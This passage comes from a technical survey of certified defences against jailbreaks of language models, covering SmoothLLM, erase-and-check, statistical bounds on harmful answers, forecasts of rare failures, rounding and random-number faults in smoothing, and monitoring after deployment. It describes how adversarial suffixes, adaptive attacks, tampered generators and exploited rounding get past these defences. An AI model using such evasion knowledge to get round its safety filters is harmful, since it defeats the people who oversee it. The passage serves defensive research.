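Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, use far fewer copies by relying on a weakness in the attacks. They found that suffixes from automated search often stop working after a few characters change. Their defence works as follows:

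1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a random q% of the characters in each.
2. Run the language model on every copy, and let a judge program decide whether each answer is a jailbreak.
3. Take a majority vote and return one of the answers that agrees with it.

Without the defence, one suffix attack succeeded on 98% of prompts against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2. Changing individual characters in more than six copies of each prompt reduced both success rates to below 1%. The defence also reduced ordinary performance somewhat. When it used 20 copies and changed 5% of the characters, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

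The guarantee depends on an assumption called k-instability, which holds that a suffix fails if and only if at least k of its characters change. The rest is counting. Let a be the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies fail, which has the probability

P( Binomial(N, a) ≥ N/2 ).

Only the altered copies are random. The prompt and the suffix are fixed, as in CERTIFY, but CERTIFY's guarantee requires no assumptions about the attack.

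#### A softer assumption

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested k-instability on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it doesn't hold. As more of a suffix's characters changed, the attacks' success rate fell gradually and levelled off above zero. Kumarappan and Mehrotra replaced k-instability with the weaker assumption that a suffix works with probability at most ε once k or more of its characters have changed.

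In their worked case, the prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and the defence changes 24. A curve fitted to the Llama 2 measurements puts the success rate below 5% at six or more changes, so they set k = 6 and ε = 0.05. A random choice of 24 positions includes at least six in the suffix with probability 97.8%, which gives a ≥ 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929. For a target of 95%, they suggest ten copies, but two would already give 99.5% because the defence wins ties. With ten copies, about 21 of a million attacks would get through.

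The figure of 21 assumes that every suffix has a 5% chance of surviving such changes, but the fitted curve is an average over many attacks. If 5% of suffixes survived all such changes and the other 95% survived none, the average would be the same, but voting would not stop the persistent 5%, and about 50,000 of a million attacks would succeed. The true figure could lie anywhere between 21 and about 50,000. The fitted curve levels off at 1.3%, which may mean that some suffixes are persistent.

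An operator can test the weaker assumption on a known suffix, but not on one that an attacker has yet to write. If 100 randomly altered copies of the known suffix, each with at least k changes, all fail, the success rate of such copies is below 3% with 95% confidence. Strict k-instability is even harder to defend, because a second working suffix of the same length that differs in at least k characters refutes it.

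Attackers also have a reason to look for prompts that aren't fragile. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that an attack that rewords the request in natural language loses its effect more slowly than a nonsense suffix. Robey and colleagues' defence, SmoothLLM, only halved that attack's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. They found that attacks adapted to SmoothLLM were no stronger than ordinary ones, but Chen and colleagues later used a stronger attack on the whole defended system. It got past SmoothLLM on 32% to 38% of 50 requests, counting any response without a refusal phrase as a success.

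*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general. It also reports that its own version resists adaptive attacks, but this resistance was measured only against the attacks tried.

### Checking every shortened prompt

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called erase-and-check, which makes no assumptions about fragility. To protect against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it runs a safety filter on the full prompt and on each of the 20 versions made by removing between 1 and 20 tokens from the end. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

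If an attacker appends 20 tokens or fewer to a request, one of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is the original request. So if the filter recognises the original request as harmful, erase-and-check also flags that request with any suffix of up to 20 tokens. With a deterministic filter, this guarantee has no failure probability, so it needs no correction for a million queries.

The method can label a prompt harmful if one shortened version is flagged, because users have little reason to make harmless prompts look harmful. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same shortened prompts cannot certify against a suffix longer than half the maximum number of erased tokens.

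It remains uncertain how often the filter recognises a plain harmful request. DistilBERT, a small trained classifier, recognised all 120 test requests. If those were drawn at random from the harmful requests that a service receives, the filter could still miss up to 2.5% of the harmful requests it receives, or 25,000 in a million, at 95% confidence. Llama 2 recognised 92% of 520 requests. Kumar and colleagues ran it 60,000 times to average out its randomness, and put the error for those 520 requests below one percentage point with 99.9% confidence. For new requests from the same source, the sampling error is about two points either way.

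Every extra check is also another chance of a false alarm. With up to 20 erased tokens, the Llama 2 version labelled 97% of harmless prompts correctly, so it would block about 30,000 of a million harmless prompts. The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker can put tokens anywhere in the prompt. With DistilBERT, allowing for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request.

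Kumar and colleagues offer a faster version that checks a random sample of the shortened prompts. It caught more than 90% of attacks in their test when it checked 30% of the shortened prompts, but it has no certificate. If only one shortened prompt would trigger the filter, a 30% sample includes it 30% of the time, and a blocked attacker can try again.

### One prompt, many answers

Language models usually choose each token at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. If n sampled answers are all harmless, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is

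1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

With 1,000 harmless answers and 99% confidence, the limit is 0.53%, which still allows 5,300 harmful answers if a million users send that prompt.

The limit also depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. In Nazeri and colleagues' example, a prompt produced no harmful samples at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

Their main method instead produces lower bounds on the probability of harm. It searches for harmful answers and adds up the exact probabilities that the model assigns to them. The total has no sampling error and can't exceed the true probability of harm, but it doesn't limit how high that probability could be.

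### A stated distribution of prompts

A service receives too many different prompts to certify each one this way. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying systems built on language models, describes the usual alternative. The certifier defines a distribution of prompts, draws N of them independently, and counts the acceptable answers. A Clopper–Pearson interval then contains the system's true success rate on that distribution with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee is marginal, so a particular prompt may fail every time.

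Suppose 50 prompts all get acceptable answers. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^50, which is 5% when p is 5.8%. The probability is higher at lower failure rates, so at 95% confidence the test rules out only rates above about 6%. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 7.1%. A single failure among the 50 raises the one-sided limit to 9.1%.

| Prompts tested, no failures | Failure rate, at most (95% confidence) | Failures in a million at that rate | Failures in a million (99.9% confidence) |
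|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 | 129,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 11,900 | 27,300 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 2,990 | 6,880 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 300 | 691 |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 30 | 69 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 2.3 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% requires only 2.3 times as many prompts, but dividing the permitted failure rate by ten requires ten times as many. To show with 95% confidence that a service will average no more than one failure in a million queries, the tester needs about three million prompts with no failures. If the service will receive only a million queries, the test needs more prompts than the service will ever handle.

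Developers can also make the interval less reliable by testing several systems and keeping the best. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) addresses this problem for guardrails, which are language models that screen inputs for attacks. It computes a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the share of attacks that each candidate instruction misses, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of candidates. If there are 100 candidates and one of them misses none of 50 attacks, the correction raises its limit from 5.8% to 14.1%. If it misses none of 1,000 attacks, the corrected limit is 0.76%.

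Even a sound interval applies only to the distribution that the certifier specified. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studies models that answer only when their stated confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise pass the question on. The researchers chose thresholds on ARC, a set of science questions, to keep the error rate at or below 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the limit on TruthfulQA, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. The certification procedure had approved ARC thresholds for only two of the five, and those two exceeded the limit by 1.3 and 10.8 points.

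### Forecasting rare failures

If three million test prompts are too many, a developer can measure more about each prompt and extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that produced no failure in testing may have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 or one in a trillion, and the difference matters over millions of queries.

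Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, which describes how the largest of many random values grows with their number, suggests that for many distributions the score that marks the top 1/n of prompts rises linearly with ln n. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

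In terms of probabilities, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. For example, suppose the fitted line puts the worst prompt in 100 at 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 at 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third with each step:

| Prompts | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
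| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% |

#### How well the forecasts did

For the main tests, a language model wrote up to 100,000 prompts on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

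The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These larger errors may matter little when the forecast and the actual value are both tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

Those tests mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single run. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. When no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but a later one did, they predicted this 75% of the time. They also forecast how often different system prompts, the developer's standing instructions, would lead a model to choose power-seeking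 or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average absolute error of these forecasts was 0.05.

#### Why a forecast is not a certificate

A Clopper–Pearson interval is valid for any failure rate, as long as the draws are independent. The forecast also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the tested range. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 uses an unusual format that always makes the model fail despite its training. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of these, in which case the ten highest scores would not reflect them.

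Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates for their forecasts and list adding them as future work. Their simulated deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than their tests. They drew test and deployment prompts from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that real attackers adapt.

### The same thousand tests, applied to a million prompts

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts drawn from the expected traffic and sees no failures. At 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most 0.30%, so a million prompts should produce no more than 2,990 failures on average.

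If the developer also measures elicitation probabilities and gets the line in the last example, the forecast is about 1.3 failures in a million queries, with a 74% chance of at least one. If the worst prompt in 1,000 had an elicitation probability of 10^(−3.5) on that line instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast would be about 4.9 failures. Both forecasts are far below 2,990 because they exclude the unseen kinds of prompt that the interval allows for. Measuring elicitation probabilities can't lower the certified limit below 0.30% without a further assumption, because prompts that always fail could make up that share of the traffic and still have a 5% chance of not appearing in the test.

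A developer can use both the forecast and the interval. The forecast suggests that a failure is likely, which is a good reason to fix the model before release. Only the interval supports a statement with a known error rate, but its limit of 2,990 failures may be too high to promise.

### When the service changes

The claims differ in how long they last after the test:

| Claim | What is random | New users | New version of the chat model | New temperature |
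|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token smoothing of a detector | Noise on one prompt | Holds for that prompt | Holds if the detector stays the same | Holds if the detector stays the same |
| SmoothLLM | Character changes in one prompt | Holds only if their attacks are as fragile | Needs new measurements | Needs new measurements |
| Erase-and-check, deterministic filter | Nothing | Holds for every request the filter recognises | Holds if the filter stays the same | Holds |
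| Limit on harmful answers to one prompt | The model's answers | Holds for that prompt | Needs a new test | Needs a new test |
| Interval over a prompt distribution | Prompts and answers | Needs a new test | Needs a new test | Needs a new test |
| Forecast | Prompts | Needs a new forecast | Needs a new forecast | Needs a new forecast |

Erase-and-check guarantees that a filter will flag certain prompts. This guarantee lasts longest because it doesn't depend on the chat model behind the filter, so it still holds if the operator replaces that model. The measured recognition rates of 92% and 100% don't necessarily apply to new users, who may send kinds of harmful requests that the filter recognizes poorly.

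As with the proxy certificate, a small change in traffic only adds to the limit. If 1% of prompts come from outside the tested distribution, the limit rises from 0.30% to 1.3%. No similar adjustment exists for a new model version or temperature unless the developer can bound how much the answers change.

Repeating a 1,000-prompt test for every version is practical, but the chance of error accumulates across versions as it does across queries. With 12 versions a year, each tested at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one limit is false can reach 46%. A Bonferroni correction keeps that chance to at most 5% and raises the limit for a test with no failures from 0.30% to 0.55%.

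## Failures from rounding and random numbers

The failure levels calculated so far cover only errors caused by an unlucky draw of noise. The proof behind CERTIFY also assumes that the computer does exact arithmetic, that the noise values are independent draws from a normal distribution, and that the base classifier treats each noisy copy separately. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) give a simple example that breaks the last assumption, a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another class afterwards. This classifier would receive false certificates even with ordinary noise.

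Let ε be the probability that the computation departs from these assumptions in a way that affects the certificate. The chance of a false certificate is then at most α + ε, where the operator chooses α but rarely knows ε.

### Radii that round up

Computers store most numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits, and round each result to fit. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for certificates that rounding had made slightly too large. They mostly tested methods that use no sampling. For example, the safe radius for a linear classifier with weights w and offset b is exactly |w·x + b|/‖w‖. If the computed radius is too large, even in the 13th decimal place, it may contain an input that the classifier assigns to a different class. Their program moves from the original input towards the decision boundary,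 stops just within the computed radius, and tries thousands of perturbations that differ only in their last digits.

On random linear classifiers, the search succeeded about half the time, which makes sense because rounding raises the radius about as often as it lowers it. Rounding also affects the measured length of the perturbation. When the researchers replaced that length with a guaranteed upper bound, the success rate fell to about 5%. They also tested verifiers for small neural networks. One wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images, and another 1,531 of 9,671.

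The error can be far larger than one in the 13th decimal place, which few users would care about. Jin and colleagues also constructed a linear classifier on which the attack still worked after they subtracted 0.1 from the radius, so subtracting a fixed safety margin does not guarantee robustness in general. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. Reporting the lower limit of the radius cut the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

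#### The disputed result on smoothing

Jin and colleagues also attacked randomized smoothing on a small network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. At α = 0.001 and their highest noise level, they reported violations for 21.11% of certified images with 100 noisy copies and 4.79% with 10,000. At their lowest noise level, the figures were 0.24% and 0.05%.

Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result. They suspect it came from the chance voting errors described earlier, because the attack needed only one wrong majority vote among 1,000 candidate inputs. Suppose the smoothed classifier assigns the right class a probability of 60% at every one of those inputs. A vote among 100 fresh noisy copies is then wrong about 1.7% of the time, so at least one of the 1,000 votes is almost certain to be wrong even though the certificate is true. With 10,000 copies per vote, a vote is practically never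 wrong.

The drop from 21.11% to 4.79% also suggests sampling luck, since taking more samples doesn't reduce rounding errors. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to α. Voráček and Hein say that if the attack does work, it only strengthens the case for a repair. The 21% figure is weak evidence of a rounding fault in smoothing. This objection doesn't apply to the results on linear classifiers and verifiers, which don't depend on sampling.

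### How rounding gives the input away

Voráček and Hein found a different and much larger problem, which is that rounding can leave a trace of the original input in the last digits of its noisy copies. Smoothing works because noisy copies of neighbouring inputs look alike, and this trace can make them distinguishable.

If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding noise of −0.811 to a pixel with value 0.824 gives 0.013. Noise values of that size have three decimals, so any noisy copy of 0.824 that lands near zero also has three decimals. Adding noise of 0.0137 to a black pixel, which has value 0, gives 0.0137, with four decimals. Anyone who sees 0.0137 therefore knows that the original pixel was not 0.824.

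A classifier can check for this by subtracting 0.824 and adding it back. The value 0.013 comes back unchanged, while 0.0137 comes back as 0.014. Voráček and Hein used this check as a base classifier for a one-pixel image, with ordinary computer arithmetic and σ = 0.5. It returned class 1 on essentially all of 100,000 noisy copies of 0.824, but on only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. The standard method certified a radius of 1.26 around 0.824, using a looser bound than Clopper–Pearson, which would have given 1.9. The certificate is wrong because the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is only 0.82 away. Rounding the radius down to a multiple of 0.05 would have given 1.25, which is still too large.

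These traces accumulate across a full image. If each of 1,536 values (half of those in a CIFAR-10 image) has a 99% chance of being compatible with a slightly different original, the whole noisy copy is compatible with that original only about twice in ten million draws. The votes around one image then provide almost no information about its neighbours.

The researchers then built a classifier that received certificates of radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, grouped into two classes, even though a perturbation no longer than 1 could change the predicted class of each image. A dishonest vendor who knew a regulator's test images could use such a classifier for those images and an ordinary network for everything else.

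Normally trained networks showed no comparable effect. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy under the standard and repaired methods differed by at most one percentage point. The fault is therefore proven for classifiers built to exploit it, and nobody has shown that it matters for others. But smoothing is appealing because its theorem holds for every base classifier, including one from an untrusted supplier, and the standard implementation loses that property.

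### Drawing whole-number noise

Tracking the rounding errors through a deep network would not give useful certificates. For the networks usually used with smoothing, Voráček and Hein estimate that simple layer-by-layer bounds would multiply a small error by 10³⁰ to 10¹³⁰. Their repair instead removes the revealing digits before the network receives the image:

1. Treat each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and put a step in front of the network that rounds noisy values to whole numbers.
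2. Compute the probability of each whole-number noise value to high precision, once, in advance.
3. For each pixel value, draw a random 64-bit integer and look up the noise value it corresponds to.
4. Add that noise to the pixel. Adding whole numbers of this size involves no rounding.

The smoothing theorem still applies because the network and the rounding step together form another base classifier. The method requires only fair, independent random bits. In the one-pixel example, it correctly certifies a radius of 0.6.

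The running time depends on whether each image gets fresh noise:

| Seconds per image | Standard method | Repaired, noise reused | Repaired, fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | 9.82 | 9.87 | 31.70 |
| ImageNet, 10,000 copies | 8.65 | 8.67 | 129 |

Voráček and Hein describe the extra computing time as negligible, which is true for a fixed test set that can share one set of noise. A public service needs fresh noise for each query, so the repair makes certification about 3 times slower on CIFAR-10 and 15 times slower on ImageNet. For a million ImageNet images with 10,000 copies each, the total rises from about 2,400 GPU-hours to 35,800. They consider the slow sampling an implementation issue, so better code may remove much of the slowdown.

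Even the repaired sampler has a small error rate, because a 64-bit integer occasionally falls too close to the boundary between two noise values to determine which is correct. Over 100,000 copies of an ImageNet picture, the chance of at least one such draw is at most 2⁻¹⁸, or about 4 in a million. This is far below an α of 0.001, but 3,800 times the 10⁻⁹ needed for a strict guarantee over a million queries. The researchers solve this by detecting these draws and counting each affected copy as a vote against the class. 128-bit integers would also work, because they lower the bound to about 2 × 10⁻²⁵.

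### An altered random number generator

Computers usually get their random bits from a pseudorandom generator, a fixed calculation that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tested how far an attacker could distort smoothing certificates by changing only the generator.

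The attacks modify PCG64, the default random number generator in the numerical library NumPy. NumPy converts each 64-bit number it produces into a normally distributed value. Eight of the bits choose a slice of the bell curve, one sets the sign, and the other 55 set the position within the slice. One attack makes some negative values positive by flipping their sign bit. Another changes the slice bits to make the noise smaller, and a third changes the distribution of the position bits.

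The researchers certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25, 10,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001. They compared the radii with those from the unaltered generator, using only images that received the same class both times.

| Change to the generator | Radius understated | Radius overstated by more than half | Largest overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every negative value made positive | 24% of images | 28% | 81-fold |
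| One negative value in five made positive | 34% | 9% | 18-fold |
| Slice bits changed in every draw | 14% | 26% | 41-fold |
| Slice bits changed in one draw in five | 22% | 7% | 6-fold |
| Position bits reshaped, strongest version | 58% | 4% | 2-fold |

The 81-fold error is an overestimate on a single image. With 10,000 copies, no radius can exceed 3.20σ, or 0.80, so that image's normal radius was below 0.01. The share of images whose radius was overstated by more than half better measures the damage. Dahiya and colleagues don't report how large the underestimates were, and two runs without tampering would also differ slightly in both directions. An attacker could still use underestimates to make a service abstain or waste computing time on extra samples.

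Flipping the sign of one in five negative noise values makes 60% of the values positive and raises their average from zero to 0.16σ, or about ten brightness levels out of 255. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this moves the centre of the noise by 2.2, much further than the largest possible radius of 0.80. The certificate therefore describes a brighter image than the one the user submitted.

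#### Getting past the tests

The US standards institute NIST publishes a suite of 15 statistical tests for random bits. Dahiya and colleagues report that their attack evades the suite at its default settings, but this is true only of the milder versions. The version with the 81-fold error failed the simplest test, which compares the numbers of ones and zeros, in all 1,000 streams of a million bits. The two versions that alter one value in five passed it in 299 and 309 of those streams, when a good generator should pass in at least 980. Their pass rates fell sharply only for streams longer than 100,000 bits, whereas NIST's recommended minimum for the three most revealing tests is 100 bits.

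The mild sign attack is hard to detect because it flips only one bit in 640, which lowers the share of ones from 50% to 49.84%. A tester who checked only the sign bits would find 40% ones and could detect the attack from a thousand values.

The researchers therefore recommend testing the normally distributed values as well as the raw bits. A standard normality test on 5,000 values detected all the sign attacks but missed the mildest slice attack. Every altered generator failed all six normality tests only when the sample reached 100,000 values, and at that size the unaltered generator failed one too. The researchers also call for randomness standards specific to machine learning and outside review of generator designs and code. They recommend separate tests for approving a system and for monitoring it, because the full NIST suite takes hours and is impractical to run continuously.

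The attacker needs control over the source of the noise, which could mean editing a software library, running the cloud machine that supplies the random numbers, or flipping bits in memory. Dahiya and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption but cite the precedent of Dual EC, a random number generator that the US National Security Agency backdoored and RSA made the default in one of its cryptographic libraries.

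#### Seeds and run-time checks

Even without tampering, a random number generator can be too weak for the confidence level an operator claims. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) surveyed the generators in common machine-learning software in *One RNG to Rule Them All* and found no framework that runs a full set of statistical tests on its generator. PyTorch's default seed normally comes from the operating system's random source, TF.Keras draws its default seed from a billion possible values, and Keras always uses the same fixed text.

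A service that picks its seed from a billion equally likely values can generate only a billion possible sets of noise for a given query. The probability of a false certificate is therefore either zero or at least 10⁻⁹. The endless-stream schedule gives the millionth query a level of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which the service can meet only if none of the seeds produces a false certificate. If the seed is fixed, the probability for each input is either 0 or 1, and an attacker who knows the seed can search offline for inputs on which the noise produces a false certificate.

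Prabhu and colleagues' tool, RNGGuard, replaces insecure random functions while a program runs. Its faster mode raised the time for one round of ordinary training from 15 to 22 seconds. A stricter mode, which also tests the random numbers as the program uses them, raised this to 132 seconds. The researchers didn't measure how much either mode slows smoothing. The stricter mode tests 100 values at a time, so it would probably miss the mildest slice attack, which the same test needed about 1,000 values to detect in Dahiya and colleagues' experiments. It would also raise a false alarm on about 1% of batches that nobody had tampered with.

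### A wrong denominator

Code can also use the wrong probability, a fault that involves neither rounding nor random numbers. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines the released code of AuditVotes, a smoothing method that discards noisy copies on which the model has low confidence. The code counts votes only among the remaining copies and puts the resulting share into the usual radius formula. If it discards nine copies in ten and 90% of the rest agree, it uses a probability of 0.9, but the smoothing proof applies to the share of all noisy copies, which is 0.09.

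On CIFAR-10, the faulty calculation reported 60.07% of images as correctly certified at radius 0.5. A valid calculation for the same filtered classifier gave 32.02%, and ordinary smoothing without the filter gave 39.17%. Some of the unsupported certificates may still be true, because a valid bound can be pessimistic. But the researchers searched for counterexamples around 128 images, selected without looking at the model's output, and confirmed a change of label inside the stated radius for 12 of them. The sample is too small to estimate how common the errors are.

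Keeping the discarded copies in the total fixes the error. Taking more samples would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong probability. Khilji and colleagues also used interval arithmetic to check how one of their own experiments converted vote counts into radii. They note that this check doesn't cover generating the noise or running the model.

### The floor under a claimed level

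Sampling errors are independent across queries when each query uses fresh noise, but a fault in the code or the random number generator can affect every query at once. Suppose an operator runs a million queries at α = 10⁻⁹ to keep the chance of any false certificate from sampling error to at most 0.1%. If q is the probability that the system has a fault that produces false certificates, the total chance is at most 0.1% + q. The operator can promise a total close to 0.1% only if q is well below 0.1%. Such a low q is hard to justify for research software, given that the standard procedure had a rounding loophole and a released method used the wrong denominator.

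A claim about a single query is even harder to support. To say that a particular certificate has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of being false, the operator needs that much confidence in the code, the generator and the hardware combined. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an undiscovered bug makes 1% of certificates false. The bug alone then gives any certificate a one-in-a-million chance of being false, a thousand times the claimed level. Lowering α to 10⁻¹⁶ would barely reduce the risk, because almost all of it comes from the bug.

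Very small levels can also cause rounding problems. In single-precision arithmetic, 1 − 10⁻⁹ rounds to exactly 1, so a program that stores the confidence level this way requires complete certainty and never certifies anything. In double precision, the same happens for levels below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

An isolated hardware error is less of a concern during the voting, because it changes only one of the base classifier's 100,000 votes. An error in the final count or the radius calculation could do more harm, but these steps take little enough computation to run twice on different machines.

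Testing can uncover some shared faults before launch. The exact radius of a two-class linear classifier is known, so an operator can run the whole system on one and compare its results with the exact values. This would quickly reveal noise with too many positive values, but not the rounding trace, because a linear classifier doesn't examine the last digits. Testing also can't establish a failure rate of one in a billion. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about three billion runs with known answers and no failures, or more than 10,000 years on one GPU at 110 seconds per run.

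## Checking certificates while the service runs

Tests before launch can't establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion, and they use inputs chosen before the service had any users. Once the service is running, its operator can gather new evidence every day by counting abstentions and rechecking certificates. Statisticians have developed ways to monitor such evidence continuously, mainly to track a deployed model's error rate.

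### Tracking a deployed model's error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed an alarm that should go off only when a change in the data makes the model noticeably worse. Let R_S be the model's average loss on data like its training data, and R_T its average loss after launch. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, these are error rates. The operator chooses a tolerance ε and tests

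H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε against H₁: R_T > R_S + ε.

Before launch, the operator uses a labelled sample to compute an upper confidence limit U on R_S. After launch, the operator uses the true labels of new inputs, which may arrive late, to compute a lower confidence limit L on R_T. L comes from a confidence sequence, so the operator can update it after every label. An alarm goes off the first time L exceeds U + ε.

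If H₀ is true, a false alarm requires U to be too low or L to be too high at some point. If these events have probabilities of at most δ_S and δ_T, the chance of a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T, however long the monitoring lasts. This guarantee requires independent observations and a loss with known limits. If the data keep drifting, R_T becomes the average risk over all inputs so far. Betting bounds assume that every observation has the same mean, so for this case Podkopaev and Ramdas use a bound from *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) that allows the mean to change.

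In their simulations, 1,000 labelled source examples put U about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, L therefore had to exceed that rate by about 7.5 points to set off the alarm. They also tested a small digit classifier on corrupted images, in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10 points. Only shifting the digits sideways was consistently harmful, although a person would probably find it the mildest corruption. On CIFAR-10, they monitored a model that returns sets of possible labels. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently made the sets miss the right label too often.

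The average error rate over all inputs reacts slowly to a late change. If a model with a 10% error rate runs for 90,000 queries and the rate then jumps to 30%, the running average needs another 30,000 queries to reach 15%, even if every error is known. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. A false alarm will eventually occur, but the average time until the first one is at least 1/δ steps. With δ = 0.001 and one step per day, that is nearly three years. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another method for detecting such changes and shows that its expected delay shrinks as the harm grows.

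### Monitoring with few labels

The labels needed to check a running model are often slow to arrive. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that operators therefore monitor changes in the inputs, although measures of these changes correlate only weakly with actual losses in performance.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the first model's errors, then track how many inputs it flags as likely to have a large error. The second model doesn't have to predict errors well. In their tests it explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, yet they could set the thresholds so that fewer than 20% of its flags were wrong on the original data. After the data changed, the proportion of wrong flags almost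 always stayed below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that wrongly flagged inputs don't become a larger share of the traffic after launch.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use the model's own uncertainty instead of a second model. They assume that any increase in wrong flags is no larger than the share of high-loss inputs that go unflagged. In one of their tests, this assumption held while Amoukou and colleagues' assumption failed. On heavily corrupted ImageNet pictures, their method raised the alarm within 25 steps for every model they tested that adapts to new data. But in the same test their assumption failed throughout for a fixed model, which is what a smoothing service normally runs. Checking the assumption also requires labels.

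A few true labels remove the need for such assumptions. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use another model to label most of the inputs. They compute the average loss with these synthetic labels, then use the truly labelled inputs to estimate and correct the error in that average. The correction is exact on average, so poor synthetic labels delay the alarm but don't invalidate the guarantee.

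On gradually corrupted images, the risk crossed the limit at step 600. With one true label and 15 synthetic ones per step, their alarm came at about step 760. With only the true labels, it came at about step 800, and Schirmer and colleagues' label-free method raised no alarm during the test. These experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, most of it allotted to the bound after launch. Lowering that chance to 0.1% would require roughly four times as much evidence.

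Another approach chooses which outputs to check. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, send every decision with a low confidence score to an expert, along with a random share γ of the others. An error found in a random check counts 1/γ times, since it stands for the similar errors that nobody checked. The method adjusts the confidence threshold so that the expected share of errors that escape review approaches a target. It differs from the target by at most

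(1/η + 1/γ) / (expected number of errors),

where η is the size of the threshold adjustments. With γ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the possible difference is 11 percentage points if there are 1,000 errors, and the bound is useless if there are 100. The guarantee makes no assumption about the data, but it does assume that the expert is always right.

| Method | True labels needed after launch | Main assumption |
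|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | For every monitored input | Independent observations |
| Amoukou and colleagues | None | Wrong flags don't become more common |
| Schirmer and colleagues | None | Missed errors offset any increase in wrong flags |
| Zhang and colleagues | A few per step | Independent observations |
| Gibbs and colleagues | For the audited decisions | The auditor is always right |

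### Auditing issued certificates

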